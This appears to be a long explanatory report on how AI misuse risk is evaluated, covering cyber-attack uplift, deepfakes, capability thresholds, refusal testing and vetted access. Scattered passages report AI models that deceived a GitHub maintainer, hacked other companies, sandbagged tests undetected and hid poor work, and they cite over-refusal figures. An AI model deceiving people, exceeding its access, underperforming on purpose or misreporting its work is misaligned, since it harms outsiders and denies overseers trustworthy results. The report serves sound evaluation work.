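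The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but testers have no special protection until regulations are in force and ministers have authorised their particular organisation. Only some of the Act's provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked a related offence, making or possessing an AI tool adapted to create child abuse images, as not in force.

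Testers without such protection, in the UK or in countries with similar laws, have to find out what they can without generating the images. AISI says most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". A developer could, for example, search its training data for known abuse images, or check that a filter stops a request before the model generates anything. Neither check is conclusive, because a model might still produce abuse images by combining things it learned separately, and a working filter doesn't show what the model would do without it.

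Even an authorised test would miss some malicious users. The government's factsheet on the Act (2026) describes how offenders retrain ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. AISI accepts that checks on the original model before release can't fully prevent this.

### Permission to use a face or voice

Tests that imitate an adult can use a volunteer, as long as they have agreed to that particular use. Someone who lets researchers put their face into a holiday scene hasn't agreed to a sexual picture. Volunteers also need to know who will see the results and whether the company that runs the generator may keep their photographs. Researchers can delete a clip if a volunteer changes their mind, but they can't easily recall one they have published or used to train a detector.

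Some tests need consent from several people. When Northwestern University researchers put other people's faces into the video of a judge chopping wood, the judge and those people all had a stake in the result. Invented faces avoid the problem, but tests that use them can't show whether a product protects real people, such as celebrities it might recognise.

Deepfakes collected from the internet are more troubling, because the people depicted may not have consented to either the fakes or the research. A team that shares sexual deepfakes with other laboratories spreads the abuse further, even if the aim is to improve detectors. The team could instead keep the files to itself and run other people's detectors on them.

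### Studies that deceive people

A phishing trial or a test call with a cloned voice works only if people don't know which messages or calls are fake. Universities normally require an ethics committee to approve such a study before it begins. The committee asks whether researchers could learn the same thing without deception, and whether the result justifies the risk to participants. It also reviews how the researchers will get consent and when they will tell participants about the deception.

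Participants can consent without knowing the details. Employees might agree in January to receive a deceptive message at some point before June. This makes them a little more suspicious than usual, but less so than if they expected the message that afternoon. If researchers clone a manager's voice, the manager has to agree as well. To protect participants, researchers can record that someone entered a password without storing the password itself, and can avoid telling the employer who was fooled.

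Sometimes even general consent would spoil the experiment. The state legislators who received Kreps and Kriner's machine-written letters could hardly have agreed beforehand without becoming suspicious of their mail. The main harm to them was the time they lost answering constituents who didn't exist. A call in the cloned voice of a frightened relative would be much harder to justify, because it would cause real distress even if nobody sent money.

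Researchers normally debrief participants afterwards by explaining what was false and why, and often let them withdraw their data. This may not fully undo a deepfake's effect. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, the video still had some influence on participants who were warned beforehand, and an explanation afterwards might work no better. The official in the video was fictional, so any lingering suspicion couldn't hurt a real one.

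The GitHub maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no such protection. AISI had not planned to involve outsiders, so it could only work with GitHub afterwards to notify the users the model had contacted.

### What evaluators keep to themselves

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic published the record of the PyPI attack but withheld the records of its other incidents to protect the affected organisations. A full record can show outsiders how an attack worked and which weaknesses allowed it. Publishing test tasks also makes them less useful, because a later model may have been trained on the answers.

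Other omissions are harder to defend. Google did not think its three incidents required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed them only when The Wall Street Journal reported them. Meta would not tell NPR (2026) more about what its model had done. Either company could have disclosed, without identifying a victim, how many runs went wrong and whether the model stopped.

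Governments withhold results too. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US National Cyber Director told CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. The halt was evidently not total, because AISI lists a July joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

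Anthropic's corrections suggest that outside checking can suffer when readers have only a summary. Its July account relied heavily on the models' written statements that they were in a simulation, and readers could not have tested that interpretation from the summary alone. Anthropic also missed the January incident with Opus 4.6 in its first search, and found it while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the independent evaluator.

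METR's agreement gives it access to the transcripts and to Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. The investigation initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. This kind of arrangement lets an outsider check the evidence without publishing the details of an attack, but everyone else has to trust the reviewer's judgement.

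## Turning test results into a judgement of risk

After testing a model, a developer still has to decide whether it is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. Both decisions depend on how much harm people would do with it. The tests described so far measure some of what determines that harm, such as how often a model takes over a network or how much faster a novice works with its help. They don't measure how many people would misuse the model, whom they would attack or what the victims would lose.

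Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that many researchers treat success on a security benchmark as direct evidence of risk. Even if a benchmark is accurate and a model scores perfectly on it, the result only shows that the model could do harm and gives one reason why attackers might use it. A criminal gang can sensibly ignore a tool that works very well if it doesn't ease whatever limits the gang's income.

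Lukošiūtė and Swanda give a precedent from image recognition. A 2013 paper helped start a large field of research on tiny changes to a picture that make an AI system misidentify it, and more than 7,700 later papers cited it in connection with such pictures. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a malicious user causing harm in a working product with the mathematical techniques these researchers studied. People who wanted to fool a camera did something simpler, such as wearing a mask. The precedent is suggestive at best, because a successful trick of this kind might go unnoticed.

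### What makes attackers adopt a tool

Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four things that make attackers more likely to adopt an AI tool. The tool may cut the cost of something they already do, which appeals to attackers who want money. It may let them attack many victims at once, which also appeals to spies and political groups. It may be easy enough for people with little security experience to use. And it may get past existing defences at least as well as their current methods.

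The damage will also be greater if the tool appeals to people who are both very capable and intent on serious harm, if it makes a new kind of attack possible, or if it lets people who used to lack the skill carry out attacks.

Phishing emails written by AI seemed to meet all four conditions for adoption, yet reports of phishing hardly rose at first. Lukošiūtė and Swanda think this was probably because writing the message was not the bottleneck. If a phishing campaign takes ten hours and writing takes one of them, a model that writes the message instantly would let a gang run only about 11% more campaigns in the same time. The impact factors also pointed to a small effect. People could already write such emails, so the attack was not new, and a beginner with a well-written email would still have to carry out the rest of the operation.

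### High scores and moderate risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested their approach on chat assistants from 2024. The scores are outdated, but how they judged risk from them is still instructive. They used 100 requests for help with small technical tasks, worded neutrally as an attacker would probably word them, and a second version of each that revealed the malicious aim. Software marked the answers by looking for expected phrases or by running the code. For comparison, they gave the models 40 openly criminal requests from an existing benchmark, HarmBench.

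| Model | Answered openly criminal requests | Answered when the aim was clear | Answered neutral requests | Answered neutral requests correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, though the last two columns alone might look alarming. In their view, the assistants helped attackers work and learn somewhat faster but did not cut costs much, allow attacks on a much larger scale or help anyone evade defences. A complete novice still couldn't carry out a whole attack with the assistants' help.

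This verdict is the two researchers' opinion, since they did not measure attackers' costs or time. Their test also had no requests about getting into a network or moving between machines inside it. They explain that questions about getting in depend on the particular target. But Anthropic's later study of banned accounts found that moving between machines was the technique that best identified risky users, so the test left out a kind of help that may matter a great deal.

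### Is broad testing an early warning?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest estimating adoption and impact before building a benchmark. One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt, because a change in technology or circumstances can suddenly make an impractical attack practical. Testing many abilities would then give early warning of what models can do before anyone misuses them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that risk frameworks, including their own, leave things out, but reply that researchers can't study every ability or build every defence and so need some way to set priorities.

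This is a good reply for researchers choosing what to work on. It is less helpful to a developer about to release a model, because nobody can observe adoption until the model is out, and the developer can't take back an open-weight model.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. The table compares Lukošiūtė and Swanda's verdicts on chat assistants with what researchers and investigators have since found about AI agents.

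| Factor | Chat assistants, as judged in 2025 | Agents, on the evidence of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | No significant saving | A median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to take over AISI's test network from inside |
| Scale | No dramatic increase | One extortionist attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
| Accessibility | Some help with learning | An agent solved RAND's attack challenges from prompts with no real security knowledge |
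| Evasion of defences | No change | Spies had AI rebuild malware that security products had caught |
| Who uses it | A broad range, including state groups | Also a broad range, from a lone activist to suspected state spies |
| Novelty | Faster use of known techniques | Mostly the same, though one group searched for unknown flaws around the clock |
| Wider pool of attackers | Little change | Some evidence, but several known attackers were already experienced |

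Agents are much more dangerous than the chat assistants were, judging by Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own factors. Their assessment of moderate risk quickly went out of date, which supports the objection that such forecasts are unreliable. However, they had named some developments that would change their minds, including software that automates a ransomware gang's work after a break-in.

Capability scores did give some warning. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, success on capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The company started planning as though each new model could be much more dangerous. But in August 2025, Anthropic had already disclosed that a hacker had used Claude Code to extort money from organisations. The comparison is loose because the models came from different companies,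 but criminals could clearly use AI even when capture-the-flag scores were modest. In Anthropic's disclosures of September 2026, the most capable models were not the most misused, possibly because they had stronger safeguards.

It therefore makes sense to keep testing a wide range of abilities, provided the tests are cheap. It also makes sense to study adoption closely wherever a score jumps, because the jump alone doesn't show whether attackers would gain anything.

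### From a score to an amount of money

An evaluator can combine adoption, success and damage by multiplying them. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts at a certain fraud in a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected loss is

1,000 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000,000

If AI doubles only the number of attempts or only the success rate, the loss rises to $2 million. If it doubles both, the loss rises to $4 million.

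Most tests of a model measure its success rate. A model exactly as good at the fraud as a human criminal would show no improvement on such a test, but it could still double the losses by doubling the attempts. Assuming that the extra attempts succeed as often as the existing ones can also overstate the losses. If the extra 1,000 attempts come from beginners who succeed only 1% of the time, they add $500,000 rather than $1 million.

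Cost affects whether anyone makes the attempts. In the example, each attempt brings in $1,000 on average, if the criminal keeps everything the victim loses. If an attempt takes $1,500 of labour, the fraud loses money and few people will try it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an estimate by the evaluator METR that, on tasks both could do, AI cost about a thirtieth as much as skilled people. At that rate, an attempt would cost $50 and make a profit of $950. Attempts could then rise from almost none to thousands with no change in the success rate, which is a good reason to report an attack's cost as well as its success rate.

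### Nine risk models and their experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models of this kind, each for a different type of attack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Small changes in several factors therefore compound. If AI raised each factor by 20%, expected damage would roughly double, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

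The team first used past cases and reports from security companies to estimate what attackers could do with little or no AI. One expert reviewed each baseline. The team then linked the four factors to scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, so that a better score would produce a new estimate of risk.

No experiment has measured how much a given Cybench score changes the number of ransomware attacks, so experts have to estimate the effect. For one of the nine attack types, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. To cover more attack types, the team had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the models' estimates of uplift for implausible values.

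The experts also gave ranges, which the team combined by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each factor from its range and multiplies the values. In the fraud example, suppose the number of attempts, the success rate and the loss could each plausibly be half or double the estimate. The total would be $125,000 if all three were at their lowest and $8 million if all were at their highest. All three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so a typical simulation would put about 90% of the results between $300,000 and $3.3 million, a range still wide enough to support very different decisions.

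In the models, the AI of 2025 increased the estimated risk for seven of the nine attack types. The increase was not consistently larger for beginners or for experts, and all four factors contributed to it. AI helped most with getting into systems, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could identify the estimates they disagreed with, which is hard with a verdict such as "moderate".

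The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often lower quantities, and they were more certain, especially about highly capable AI. The comparison doesn't show which group was right. Even the agreement on probabilities is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because language models learn from what people have written and may repeat the same mistakes.

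The link to benchmarks also limits the range of AI capability that the risk models can cover. Their highest setting represents AI that can reliably solve every task in the benchmarks, and Claude Mythos Preview came close to the maximum on Cybench within months of the report's publication. Cybench scores therefore can't be used in the risk models to estimate how much more dangerous GPT-6.2 Astra is than Mythos Preview. Experts would have to link the risk factors to a harder test.

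### Networks of probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use in their calculations. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from each fact to those it influences. Each fact has a probability that depends on which of the facts influencing it are true.

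Suppose half of all phishing messages are written with AI, and 4% of people who receive one of these give away a password, compared with 2% for other phishing messages. Overall, 3% of recipients give one away. If new reports suggest that the share written with AI is 80%, the overall figure rises to 3.6%. The network can also be used to estimate the cause from the outcome. With the original numbers, if someone has given away a password, there is a two in three chance that the message was written with AI.

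The method's main advantage is that evaluators can combine different kinds of evidence and update one part without starting again. They could draw on a benchmark to estimate how realistic phishing messages are, a field experiment to estimate how often people respond, and a threat report to estimate how many criminals use AI. Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing and consider personal targeting, the computer systems behind a campaign, the volume of messages and AI-based defences.

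They want benchmarks, red-teaming and other evaluations to supply the probabilities. But none of these can measure how many criminals will adopt a model that isn't out yet, so someone has to estimate it. A network lets others see this estimate and how much the answer depends on it, but can't make the estimate more accurate. If experts can say only that between 10% and 80% of phishing messages will use AI, the overall success rate in the example could be from 2.2% to 3.6%.

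Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) assessed how ready malicious users were to adopt generative AI for writing malicious code, radicalising people and planning attacks. This was part of *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, their study for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and it drew on government practitioners and earlier research. They looked at how far adoption had gone, what was holding it back and what might cause a sharp rise in risk. They want police and security agencies to study possible changes in malicious users' methods as well as in the technology.

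The study came out in July 2024, before agents could carry out long attacks, and its three subjects don't include deepfakes. Its method is still useful because investigators may know things that a test of a model wouldn't reveal, such as that a gang distrusts new software or can't launder more money than it already does. Investigators can also find some of the misuse of open-weight models that developers can't see, because the police can examine a suspect's computer whichever model is on it. An evaluator could ask investigators to estimate misuse before a model is released, then compare the estimates with the misuse they later find.

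### Capability thresholds

When deciding on a release, developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than calculate expected harm. These thresholds, set out in their frontier safety policies, are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. Jackson and colleagues compared the thresholds for intrusion in the policies available by January 2026. The table paraphrases some of these thresholds.

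| Developer | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Remove obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal |
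| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Magic | Make it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure (one of several criteria) |
| Meta | Take over a well-protected company network from start to finish, much more cheaply than black-market services or in a short time |

OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns only what the model can do, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criticism applies to it directly. Magic and Meta include cost, one of the adoption factors, in their thresholds. Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to describing risk, but the company doesn't specify how much expected harm counts as severe.

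The number chosen for a threshold may be wrong. In the fraud example, an attempt cost $1,500 and brought in $1,000. A model that halved the cost to $750 would make the fraud profitable, even though it would fall far short of a threshold set at a tenfold saving.

Murray and colleagues argue more broadly that a company that doesn't measure risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are enough. Suppose AI would raise the losses in the example from $1 million to $4 million. Safeguards that prevented 90% of the losses would leave $400,000, which is less than the original amount. Safeguards that prevented only half would leave $2 million, so people would be worse off than before even though the company could still say that it had responded to a threshold.

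Even so, thresholds have a practical advantage over estimates of risk. A developer can test a model's abilities before release and commit in advance to how it will respond to the results. A forecast of how criminals will behave is easier to dispute, and a company that wants to release quickly could find an expert who expects few criminals to adopt the model. Thresholds work reasonably well as a signal to add safeguards and investigate further, but they are a poor way to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

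### How OpenAI reached "Critical"

OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. OpenAI rated the GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity. It says that the two stronger versions, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and produce parts of exploits, but could not carry out whole attacks on well-protected targets by themselves.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The company was already under pressure to take such steps. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most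 powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face, although Astra was not involved.

After more tests, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes monitoring of the model's tool use and stronger protection against misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the framework requires safeguards at this level even for use inside the company. These include encrypting stored copies of the model and alerting staff who can stop its work.

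"Critical" is therefore a rating of the model's capabilities, not of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. OpenAI's decision to release the model also depends on a judgement that the safeguards are good enough. A capability test can't support that judgement, because testers usually switch safeguards off.

GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work, followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a tool for finding and confirming exploitable flaws within limits set by the researcher, and the company initially gave access only to selected customers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system and developed working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox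 browser that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered highly severe. On ExploitGym it scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. If only about 65% of ExploitGym is solvable, as Epoch AI assumes, the two models solved about 75% and 49% of the solvable portion.

The Linux result measures exploiting flaws, and the Firefox result measures finding them. The first part of the Critical definition requires a model to do both, without human help, in many systems. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected they must be, so deciding whether a model meets it takes some judgement, even when the test results are excellent. Here the judgement was easier because OpenAI had already rated the underlying model Critical.

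OpenAI gave the same rating to both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the finding from the documentation that OpenAI published on 17 November. Results on AISI's hardened range give some outside support for where OpenAI drew the line, since both Astra models solved it reliably and GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, never did.

At least four models reached the top level in eleven weeks, and the scale can't distinguish between them. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's range in about a third of the time GPT-6 Astra needed, but the two have the same rating. The times would be more useful to a defender who wants to know how quickly to respond to an intruder.

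Ratings below a threshold may also become harder to trust. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed, could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors detecting it. This does not show that the model would do so unprompted, but a company that relies on a low score to avoid adding safeguards now needs separate evidence that the model did not underperform on purpose.

### Why deepfakes seldom have a threshold

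OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses the models against thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI, but not for synthetic media. Meta's policy comes closer to covering it, according to Jackson and colleagues, because it has a threshold for widespread economic damage from fraud. In the policy's scenario, a model runs a long scam by itself, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money. The threshold concerns the model's ability to plan and use tools over many steps, so a perfect voice clone that a human criminal used on the phone would not count.

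This is partly because these policies mainly address disasters, whereas the harm from deepfakes is usually spread over many victims. The total harm can still be serious.

Another reason is that a capability threshold is most useful for an ability that models don't have yet, because it gives a company time to prepare. Cheap services could already clone a voice convincingly by 2025, so a threshold for voice cloning would come too late to provide that time. A company could still set one for something harder, such as imitating a particular person's face and voice throughout a long live conversation.

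The harm is also hard to express in the units these policies use. A sexual deepfake of a classmate may cost the victim no money and cause no deaths, so a calculation like the one for fraud would put the harm at zero. And many makers of deepfake tools, such as the developers of undressing apps, are unlikely to publish a frontier safety policy.

Large developers can still forbid deepfakes in their ordinary rules and train models to refuse to make them. But a poor result on a deepfake test doesn't automatically lead to stronger safeguards or a delayed release, whereas a result above the cyber threshold can.

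Judged by Lukošiūtė and Swanda's factors, this difference seems too large. Deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, one person can produce them in great numbers, and plenty of evidence shows that malicious users have adopted them. They also let people with no skill at editing pictures commit a kind of abuse that used to require it. The best argument for giving intrusion priority is that, at worst, an attack on a power grid or a hospital system could kill people. That justifies stricter rules for intrusion, but deepfakes should still have a threshold.

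A company could set its risk threshold for sexual deepfakes as a number of victims. Suppose an image editor has 10 million users, one in 10,000 of them tries to undress a photograph of someone they know, and safeguards stop 90% of these attempts. If each of them tries once, with a photograph of a different person, there would be about 100 victims. A new one-click editing feature that tripled the attempts would raise this to about 300, even if the model were no better at making images. The company could check this estimate against its threshold before adding the feature. It would have to guess the number of attempts at first, but after release it could use a count from its own records.

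## Testing refusals and controls on who gets access

In the image-editor example, the assumption was that safeguards stop 90% of attempts to undress someone in a photograph. To find the real figure, evaluators send a product requests it should refuse and count how many it answers. They also send requests it should accept and count how many it refuses, because a product that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first test but be useless.

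Suppose a test has 200 harmful requests and 200 legitimate ones. One chatbot answers 10 of the harmful requests and refuses 60 of the legitimate ones, so its error rates are 5% and 30%. Another answers 30 harmful requests and refuses 4 legitimate ones, so its error rates are 15% and 2%. Which chatbot is better depends on how bad the harm would be and how many requests of each kind the product receives. Nearly all requests to a popular chatbot are legitimate, so the first chatbot would refuse far more legitimate requests than harmful ones.

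### What counts as a refusal

Refusal is only one reason a model might fail to carry out a request. In *Pentest Tests*, a security tester who writes as raesene gave 22 models the same exercises. In one exercise, the target was a data store that required no login. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited it, Claude Fable 5 refused, GPT-5.5 was blocked, GPT-5.4 didn't manage it, and Gemini 3 Flash ran out of time. Recording only success or failure would make the last four look alike. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash might succeed on another attempt, whereas someone using Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 would first have to get past a safeguard.

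Some answers are hard to classify. A model may leave out the important part, or do the work badly without admitting it, as GPT-6 Astra did on some safety research. An agent may help with eight steps of an attack and refuse the ninth. So evaluators should record how far the model got and whether its help would have been useful.

Refusal tests should measure how many people eventually get an answer, as well as how many messages are refused. In RAND's trial of novices and technical staff, many participants followed up after a refusal. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting an answer.

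### The same request from two people

The same request can have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. An administrator or a thief might ask a chatbot how to get into a company server after the only employee who knew the password has left. Someone might upload a photograph of a woman and ask an image editor to change her clothes to a swimsuit. The woman may be the user, deciding what to buy, or a classmate who knows nothing about it.

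If thieves and administrators send identical requests, the two error rates (thieves helped and administrators refused) always add up to 100%. A chatbot that answers the server question 30% of the time helps 30% of the thieves and refuses 70% of the administrators. Making it stricter lowers the first rate and raises the second by the same amount. Better training can't change this, because the chatbot has no information that distinguishes the two groups.

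If a refusal test's harmful requests are openly criminal and its legitimate ones are obviously innocent, a model can do well on both by judging requests by their wording. In Lukošiūtė and Swanda's test, for example, the models refused most openly criminal requests but answered nearly all the neutrally worded ones. Evaluators should report results for ambiguous requests separately, since a product's average score depends heavily on how many of them the test includes.

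Developers can forbid some content no matter who asks. This works well for child abuse images because nobody has a legitimate use for them in an ordinary product. For most dual-use requests, developers can refuse fewer legitimate requests and also allow fewer harmful ones only by learning something about the user or the person in the picture.

### Tests of voice cloners and image generators

Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, examined six voice-cloning services in March 2025. On four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), its researchers could easily clone a voice from publicly available audio. These four had no technical way to check that the speaker had agreed, and relied on users to declare that they had the right to clone the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, made unauthorised cloning harder.

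Four out of six is a count of products, so it doesn't show how often a malicious user would succeed on any one of them. The count is still informative because a fraudster needs only one service that works. The services may have changed since early 2025, so an evaluator would have to repeat the test before relying on the result.

Grok shows the value of such retests. After the January 2026 scandal, X announced new restrictions on altering pictures of real people. Reuters reporters then gave Grok ordinary photographs of themselves and one another, clothed, and told it that the people in them had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta declined the same or nearly identical requests.

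The Reuters reporters' method was sensible because everyone in the photographs had agreed to the test, while the prompts to Grok stated that they had not. The reporters also gave Grok more information than most malicious users would, so the requests could not have passed as innocent. The fall from 82% to 67% between the rounds is small enough to be chance. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images but the separate chatbot had not, so evaluators need to test every way people can reach a model.

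Reuters measured only one of the two error rates. OpenAI published both for its 2025 video generator, Sora 2, in the model's system card (a document describing a model's safety tests). For sexual content using a real person's likeness, the safeguards kept 98.4% of the test's outputs free of forbidden material and refused 2.4% of acceptable requests. OpenAI had collected the prompts from people trying to defeat the safeguards, so the remaining 1.6% does not show how often ordinary users got forbidden material.

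OpenAI could keep both rates low partly because it banned all sexual videos of identifiable people, so its safeguards did not need to check whether the person had consented. A test of ordinary portraits or voices would be harder, since the same output can be used for a birthday joke or a fraud. OpenAI also chose the prompts and graded the results itself, so an outside test with new prompts would be better evidence, as long as it included legitimate requests too.

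### Vetted access to hacking tools

In computer security, the main response to the two-person problem is vetted access. A developer gives the public a model that refuses most hacking requests, and offers a more helpful version to people who have shown who they are and why they need it.

Anthropic began *Project Glasswing* (2026) in April to let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to secure important software. It started with about 50 participants, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the companies added in June included power, water, health care and communications providers. Anthropic wanted to release such models more widely, but said it would first need safeguards that could stop misuse without blocking defensive work. To its knowledge, it said, no developer had yet built them.

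In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes safeguards for approved security professionals. Blanco's *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (2026) lists the new tiers as Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. All three include Mythos 5.1. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its models for the general public "block most cyber work" and that it is still trying to reduce false alarms on secure programming.

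OpenAI first tried identity-based access with GPT-5.3-Codex (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*). Its current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders a general model with fewer restrictions, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red gives them models trained for security research, including developing exploits for authorised tests. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that Google also offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first.

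OpenAI's published figures show how much difference the access tiers make. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models answered advanced security requests, such as ones about getting past a login check. *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum, collects the results for the later GPT-6 models from OpenAI's charts and system card.

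| Test | Standard access | General model with fewer refusals | Specialised cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6: advanced requests answered | 1.5% | 2.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-6: exploiting known flaws (ExploitGym) | 0% | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6: attacking known flaws remotely (RemoteExploitBench) | 0% | 0% | 94.7% |
| GPT-6: finding flaws in web applications | 0% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-6: analysing programs without their source code (SRE-Bench) | 62.5% | 88.0% | 92.8% |

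The 1.5% in the top row means that the standard model refused 98.5% of the requests. That is good if the requests came from attackers but bad if they came from defenders, and OpenAI's test doesn't specify who was asking. Similarly, the 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber is good only if the people with access to it are people who should have it. That figure also measures only how often the model was willing to answer, not how often its answers were correct.

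Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to these advanced requests. OpenAI says that approval removes the filters around the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's training still makes it refuse some highly dual-use requests. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model for Red customers. An earlier one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered only 57.3% of the requests, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

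The two 95% figures measure different things. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber had to carry out working attacks on copies of real programs in a controlled environment. It failed once, which implies there were 19 tasks. With so few tasks, its true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be from about 74% to nearly 100%.

Astra solved nothing on ExploitGym with standard safeguards but 42.4% with fewer refusals, so the zero came from the safeguards and not from a lack of ability. Park notes that the extra training for GPT-6 Cyber added only about 2 to 8 percentage points on several tests. On Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges, Astra solved 96 of 288, slightly more than GPT-6 Cyber's 90. A malicious user would therefore gain much more from getting into the programme than from the specialised training.

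### What would show that vetting works

The figures in the table show only what approved users get. An evaluator would need other tests to measure how well a company chooses those users.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are malicious. If the company wrongly admits 10% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 8% of the others, it lets in 5 attackers and turns away 796 defenders. Those 5 attackers would have a model that answers nearly everything, but the company would have to watch only about 9,200 accounts instead of everyone who uses its chatbot.

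A company can't count the wrongly admitted users it has failed to recognise, but it could ask outside testers to apply under invented identities and count how many get in. This would cover only the disguises the testers thought of. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state told Claude it was a security firm. Identity checks should make that lie harder, and a good test would measure how much harder. These checks are less helpful against an employee of a genuine security company who misuses the firm's access.

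**Stolen accounts** are a realistic danger, since the French activist in Anthropic's report ran a whole campaign with other people's access keys. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which are small devices that confirm a login. By default, automated requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from networks the customer has approved. An evaluator could give testers a copy of a volunteer's credentials and record whether they get any answers when they connect from outside those networks. Neither control would stop an intruder who had already taken over an approved user's computer.

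**Excluded defenders** are easier to find, but companies have less reason to look for them. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. An evaluator should compare approval rates and waiting times for large companies, small hospitals, independent researchers and applicants from different countries. Some defenders will never apply because they lack the paperwork or expect to be rejected, so a survey of defenders would be more informative than the company's list of applicants.

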